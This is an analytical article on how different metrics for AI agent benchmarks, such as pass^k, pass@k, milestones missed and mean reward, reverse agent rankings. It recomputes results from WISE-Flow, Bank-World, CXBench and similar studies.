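The five texting trials get very different scores depending on the metric. In this table, a trial succeeds if its final databases exactly match the answer key. Pass^k and pass@k describe a set of trials, so they aren't defined for a single trial.

| Metric | A | B | C | D | E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
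| One-shot success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.887 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Milestones missed, lenient cut-off | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Milestones missed, strict cut-off | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| pass^2 | | | | | | 0.1 |
| pass^3 | | | | | | 0 |
| pass@3 | | | | | | 0.9 |

The success rate is twice the one-shot rate because B succeeded only after a failed attempt to send. Mean similarity is more than twice the success rate because C gets half credit, D gets most of the credit and E gets full credit. MMR is 10% or 20%, depending on whether D's altered wording counts as reaching a milestone. Pass^3 is 0 because only two trials succeeded. Pass@3 is 0.9 because, of the ten possible groups of three trials, only C, D and E together contain no success.

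The choice of metric can change which agent looks better. Suppose a second agent handles the request as in trial A three times and twice gives up without calling a tool. It beats the first agent on success rate (60%) and pass^3 (0.1), but does worse on mean similarity (0.6) and missed milestones (40%).

### Six agent designs on the same tasks

The main WISE-Flow experiment is a good place to look for such reversals, because Zhou and colleagues scored every agent on several metrics. They compared six designs, each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with Qwen3-235B as the base model:

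- The plain model sees the conversation and has the tools, but no other help.
- ReAct alternates between writing down its reasoning and taking one action.
- Reflexion writes lessons after past trials and looks up the relevant ones.
- REMEMBERER stores past actions with an estimate of how useful each was, and favours those with high estimates.
- AutoGuide turns past trials into short rules of the form "in this situation, do that".
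- WISE-Flow looks up workflows and checks whether the conditions for the next step hold.

The tests covered 76 ToolSandbox tasks with ten trials each and the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench with three trials each. Zhou and colleagues had first run every task ten times to collect past experience, so the last four designs could draw on earlier attempts at the same tasks. This advantage over the plain model and ReAct makes the experiment a weak test of whether memory helps with new tasks. The advantage matters less for comparing metrics, since every metric scores the same trials.

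### More successes but fewer reliable tasks

These are the τ²-bench results with Qwen3:

| Agent design | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | Milestones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE-Flow | 0.395 | 0.252 | 0.193 | 36.65% |
| Plain model | 0.395 | 0.222 | 0.132 | 43.84% |
| ReAct | 0.348 | 0.222 | 0.184 | 57.50% |
| Reflexion | 0.345 | 0.216 | 0.167 | 45.66% |
| AutoGuide | 0.322 | 0.211 | 0.149 | 51.12% |
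| REMEMBERER | 0.319 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 52.05% |

The plain model ties for first place on pass^1 but comes fifth on pass^3, where ReAct comes second. ReAct does worse than the plain model on pass^1 and comes last on milestones, missing far more than the plain model does.

We can work out how this happened, because the three pass^k values determine how many tasks an agent solved zero, one, two or three times. The plain model's pass^3 of 0.132 means it solved 15 of the 114 tasks every time. Pass^2 gives full credit for those tasks and a third of the credit for each task solved twice, so a value of 0.222 implies 31 tasks solved twice. Its pass^1 of 0.395 means 135 successful trials in total, which leaves 28 tasks solved once. The same calculation for ReAct and WISE-Flow gives these counts, to the nearest whole task:

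| Agent design | Never solved | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved all three times | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 40 | 28 | 31 | 15 | 65% |
| ReAct | 50 | 30 | 13 | 21 | 56% |
| WISE-Flow | 43 | 29 | 20 | 22 | 62% |

The plain model's lead over ReAct on pass^1 comes from the many tasks it solved in two of three trials. Each of those tasks counts as two-thirds of a success on pass^1 and as nothing on pass^3. The plain model ranks first among these three designs on pass@3 and last on pass^3.

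If successful trials missed no milestones, then ReAct missed about 88% of the milestones in its failed trials, compared with 72% for the plain model. ReAct seems to have either finished a task or stalled near the start. One possible reason is that its rigid format makes it take much the same steps each time, so it repeats both its good starts and its bad ones. The plain model may have improvised more, getting further in its failures but also sometimes failing tasks it could solve. This explanation is a guess based on summary scores, and only the trajectories could confirm it.

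The plain model and WISE-Flow have the same success rate, but WISE-Flow missed fewer milestones. It solved slightly fewer tasks at least once, but seven more in every trial. A workflow that supplies the same steps in every trial could plausibly make the agent more consistent on tasks it can solve and help it get further in those it fails.

With Claude as the base model, AutoGuide showed the same kind of reversal. Its pass^1 was slightly lower than the plain model's (0.453 against 0.462) and it missed more milestones (39.62% against 36.92%), but its pass^3 was higher (0.333 against 0.272). ReAct beat the plain model on all three metrics, though only barely on pass^3, so the Qwen3 result is not a general feature of ReAct.

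WISE-Flow leads or ties on every metric that Zhou and colleagues report for τ²-bench, with both base models, so none of these reversals affects first place on those metrics. Zhou and colleagues don't report pass@3, on which the plain model beats WISE-Flow by three tasks with Qwen3.

### Success, milestones and similarity on ToolSandbox

| Agent design | Qwen3: success | Qwen3: missed | Qwen3: similarity | Claude: success | Claude: missed | Claude: similarity |
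|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 77% | 9.75% | 0.856 | 87% | 6.99% | 0.871 |
| ReAct | 76% | 9.70% | 0.858 | 92% | 3.72% | 0.911 |
| Reflexion | 84% | 9.79% | 0.866 | 87% | 5.42% | 0.875 |
| REMEMBERER | 78% | 8.51% | 0.871 | 95% | 2.47% | 0.914 |
| AutoGuide | 87% | 5.08% | 0.911 | 91% | 2.90% | 0.911 |
| WISE-Flow | 88% | 3.69% | 0.923 | 95% | 2.46% | 0.910 |

With Qwen3, Reflexion raised the plain model's success rate from 77% to 84%, but the share of milestones missed hardly changed, so Reflexion must have missed a larger share of milestones in the trials it failed. If successful trials missed no milestones, the plain model missed about 42% of them in its failed trials and Reflexion about 61%. Both figures are upper limits, because Zhou and colleagues don't define success on ToolSandbox, and a trial might count as successful despite a missed milestone.

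The reported standard deviations fit this explanation. The share of milestones missed varied much more across Reflexion's trials (a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points) than across the plain model's (6.0). Perhaps Reflexion's written lessons helped in most trials but occasionally led the agent to give up early or follow the wrong procedure. With Claude, Reflexion had the opposite effect, lowering the share of milestones missed from 6.99% to 5.42% while the success rate stayed at 87%.

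The other odd result is that WISE-Flow with Claude has the lowest MMR but only the fourth-highest similarity. Partial matches like the one in trial D could easily cause this. WISE-Flow's similarity is 0.004 below REMEMBERER's, and about 27 trials like D among the 760 would account for the difference. A developer could check this by looking at the fields where Lu and colleagues allow loose matches.

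The MMR lead is even smaller. WISE-Flow missed 2.46% of milestones and REMEMBERER 2.47%. If an agent missed one milestone out of four in just one of the 760 trials, its MMR would rise by 0.03 points, three times the difference between the two designs, so they are practically equal on this metric. Zhou and colleagues also contradict their table by writing that WISE-Flow's ratio is 0.01% *higher* than REMEMBERER's.

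### How far to trust these reversals

With Qwen3 on τ²-bench, WISE-Flow's pass^1 is 0.395, with a large standard deviation of 0.248. It describes how much a typical task's results vary across its three trials, and readers can infer little from it about the uncertainty in the overall average. A task with mixed results has a standard deviation of 0.577, and WISE-Flow had 49 such tasks out of 114. The other tasks have a standard deviation of 0, so the average over all the tasks is 0.248.

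The standard deviation is therefore another measure of consistency. It also supports the claim that ReAct was more consistent than the plain model. ReAct had mixed results on 43 tasks, compared with 59 for the plain model.

The ToolSandbox standard deviations probably mean the same thing, since they are too large to be the variation in success rate between runs of 76 tasks. WISE-Flow's standard deviation of 7.68 points with Claude is therefore larger than the uncertainty in its success rate, and the three-point gap between matched and random workflows is less likely to be due to chance than that figure suggests.

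The number of trials gives a better idea of the noise. These rough estimates cover only the variation between repeated trials of the same tasks:

| Comparison (Qwen3) | Difference in points | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model over ReAct, pass^1 | 4.7 | about 3 |
| ReAct over plain model, pass^3 | 5.3 | at most 5 |
| ReAct over plain model, milestones missed | 13.7 | at most 4 |
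| Plain model over WISE-Flow, milestones missed | 7.2 | at most 4 |
| Reflexion over plain model, ToolSandbox success | 7 | at most 2 |

Both the milestone gap between ReAct and the plain model and Reflexion's gain in success are unlikely to be due to chance. ReAct's lead on pass^3 is much less certain, because it amounts to six tasks and each task counts as all or nothing. Six designs, two base models and several metrics also make for many pairs to compare, and a few would swap places by luck. Ten trials per task on τ²-bench would have made the pass^3 comparison far more convincing.

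One published value also looks wrong. ReAct's pass^3 with Claude is 0.278, but three trials of 114 tasks can't produce that number, since 31 tasks that succeeded in all three trials would give 0.272 and 32 would give 0.281. Some trials may be missing from that average.

Zhou and colleagues designed WISE-Flow and also set up the five designs they compared it with. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives, which is a reason to doubt the size of WISE-Flow's lead. Uneven tuning is less of a problem for reversals among the other five designs, because the researchers had no favourite among them.

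The base models date from 2025, and the best of these agents solved only 56% of telecom trials. Leading models now routinely exceed 80%, which leaves less room for pass^1 and pass^3 to differ. Results from newer models on harder tasks are therefore more useful for comparing current agents.

### Four newer models on banking tasks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight trials per task. Half the tasks involve a conversation with a simulated bank employee, who provides information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. A trial earns a reward between 0 and 1 for the requirements it meets, but the reward is 0 if it breaks a mandatory one, such as waiting for approval before a payment. A full pass meets every requirement. The table shows the results for the 25 conversational tasks.

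| Model | Mean reward | Full passes (pass^1) | At least one pass in eight (pass@8) | All eight pass (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

The ranking by pass@8 is the exact reverse of the ranking by pass^8. Grok solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, while Sol solved 14 at least once and five every time. The order of Opus and Gemini is uncertain because they differ by one task on each metric. The difference between Sol and Grok is much better supported. Sol had mixed results on nine tasks and Grok on 22. The pass^1 and pass^2 figures imply scores of about 0.75 for Sol and 0.18 for Grok on Rabanser and colleagues' scale of outcome consistency.

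Gemini also earned a higher mean reward than Sol but had fewer full passes. Gemini had 31 trials with partial credit and Sol had three, with an average reward above 0.9 for these trials. Gemini had many near misses, while Sol almost always either met every requirement or scored zero. Whether a near miss deserves 0.9 depends on what was missing. A bank, for example, might care a lot about an incomplete record even if the right amount reached the right account.

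Mean reward and full-pass rate also rank Gemini and Opus differently on the 25 tasks without a conversation. Gemini had the higher mean reward (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus had more full passes (42.0% against 38.5%). Opus solved six of these tasks in all eight trials, and Gemini solved none of them in all eight. These tasks have no simulated user, so changes in a user's wording between trials can't explain Gemini's inconsistency on them.

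Rupawalla considers the differences in mean reward and full passes on conversational tasks inconclusive. The 95% interval for Opus's full-pass rate runs from 30.5% to 57.5%, and the intervals for the other three models overlap it heavily. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, graded the requirements that needed judgment. When Opus regraded the same trials, Gemini overtook Opus by 0.005 on mean reward, but Opus stayed first on full passes. Grok also played the simulated employee, which might have helped or hindered it as an agent.

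A bank would probably learn more from the individual tasks than from any of the four columns. In one task, the agent has to hold some funds and then arrange to verify the recipient; Sol passed all eight trials and Grok passed none. In another, the instructions change partway through, and Grok passed six trials while Sol passed none. A bank that knows which kind of work it needs done may reasonably prefer the model with the lower average.

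The same disagreement appears in *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. When a constraint was ambiguous, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 tied on pass@3, each solving 49.0% of tasks at least once in three trials. But GLM-5.3 solved 31.3% in all three trials, compared with 25.5% for GPT-Sol.

### Missing fewer steps but failing more often

An agent can also carry out more of the required steps and still solve fewer tasks. Cao and colleagues counted the expected actions that three models failed to take on τ-bench's airline tasks, with four trials per task:

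| Model | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 | Expected actions missed per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 74% | 0.30 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 28% | 62% | 0.70 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 18% | 62% | 0.28 |

Mistral missed the fewest expected actions but had the lowest success rate, probably because it took actions it shouldn't have. Its actions complied with the airline's policy in only 36% of trials, compared with 77% for Kimi, and any unwanted change to the database makes a trial fail. Tasks where the agent should refuse also have no expected actions, so an agent that wrongly grants the request is still counted as missing none. Kimi seems to have left more work undone but made fewer unwanted changes.

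A metric that counts only missed steps would therefore rank Mistral first on these tasks. The same weakness gives trial E a perfect MMR, but here it reverses a ranking of real agents. The count would still be useful to a developer for diagnosis, because Kimi needs to finish more of the work and Mistral needs to take fewer actions.

A stricter definition of success can also lower pass^k much more than pass@k. When Cao and colleagues added their conditions on policy, honesty and the user's wishes, GPT-5's pass@4 on the retail tasks fell only from 92% to 87%, but its pass^4 fell from 58% to 24%. A violation in any of the four trials fails the task on pass^4, while pass@4 requires only one trial to succeed.

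Newer models show a similar gap between reaching the right result and following the right process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in regulated areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare, and scored the final state and the process separately. For example, an agent might file a bank dispute correctly but fail to tell the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. Of the 840 trials, 69.3% reached the right final state, but only 13.8% both reached it and passed the process checks.

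Two of the models ranked differently under the two metrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the right final state in 77.5% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 64.2%, but GPT-5.4 passed both checks more often, at 20.8% against 13.3%. The latter difference is only nine trials, and the 95% intervals overlap. A language model made many of the process judgments. An expert who reviewed 120 trials agreed with it 88% of the time, but rejected about 30% of those it had passed. The overall gap between the two metrics is too large for such errors to explain, but the order of these two models is uncertain.

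Yu and colleagues ran each task once per model, so their results don't measure consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* notes that researchers too often rely on a single run. One run can't show whether an agent gives the required notice in every banking conversation or in only half of them, a difference that would matter a great deal to a regulator.

### When rankings mostly agree

Large comparisons usually find much more agreement between metrics. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) scores 20 models on how much of each task they covered and counts a task as passed if the score reaches a threshold. Model rankings at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 had a correlation of 0.965. The stricter threshold lowered the pass rate from 89.6% to 82.2% for Muse Spark, one of the top models, and from 55.8% to 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A stricter definition can therefore widen the gap between a strong model and a weak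 one without changing their order.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, reports a correlation of 0.902 between average score and pass rate. One exception was Qwen Code, a program for running models as agents, which ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate when it ran GPT-6 Sol. We would expect this difference from an agent that either finishes a task or gets very little of it right. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate at every threshold, so the choice of threshold hardly affected the top of the table.

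Rankings by pass^k may be more sensitive to the threshold, because a single trial below it fails the whole task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared pass^3 rankings at different thresholds with the ranking at 0.75. Kendall's correlation was 0.93 at a threshold of 0.80 and 0.74 at 0.90. Ignoring ties, this means that about one in 29 pairs of models changed order at 0.80, and about one in eight at 0.90.

These correlations are high partly because the models vary widely in ability. Almost any sensible metric will put a model that solves 90% of tasks above one that solves 40%, and those easy comparisons dominate the correlation. In ToolTurns, too, the two success rates ranked agents almost identically, although dialogue quality ranked them differently. But a company choosing an agent has usually ruled out the weak ones already, so its shortlist is more likely to resemble the four models in Bank-World.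 Their full-pass rates on conversational tasks were within eight points of each other, and their order depended on the metric.
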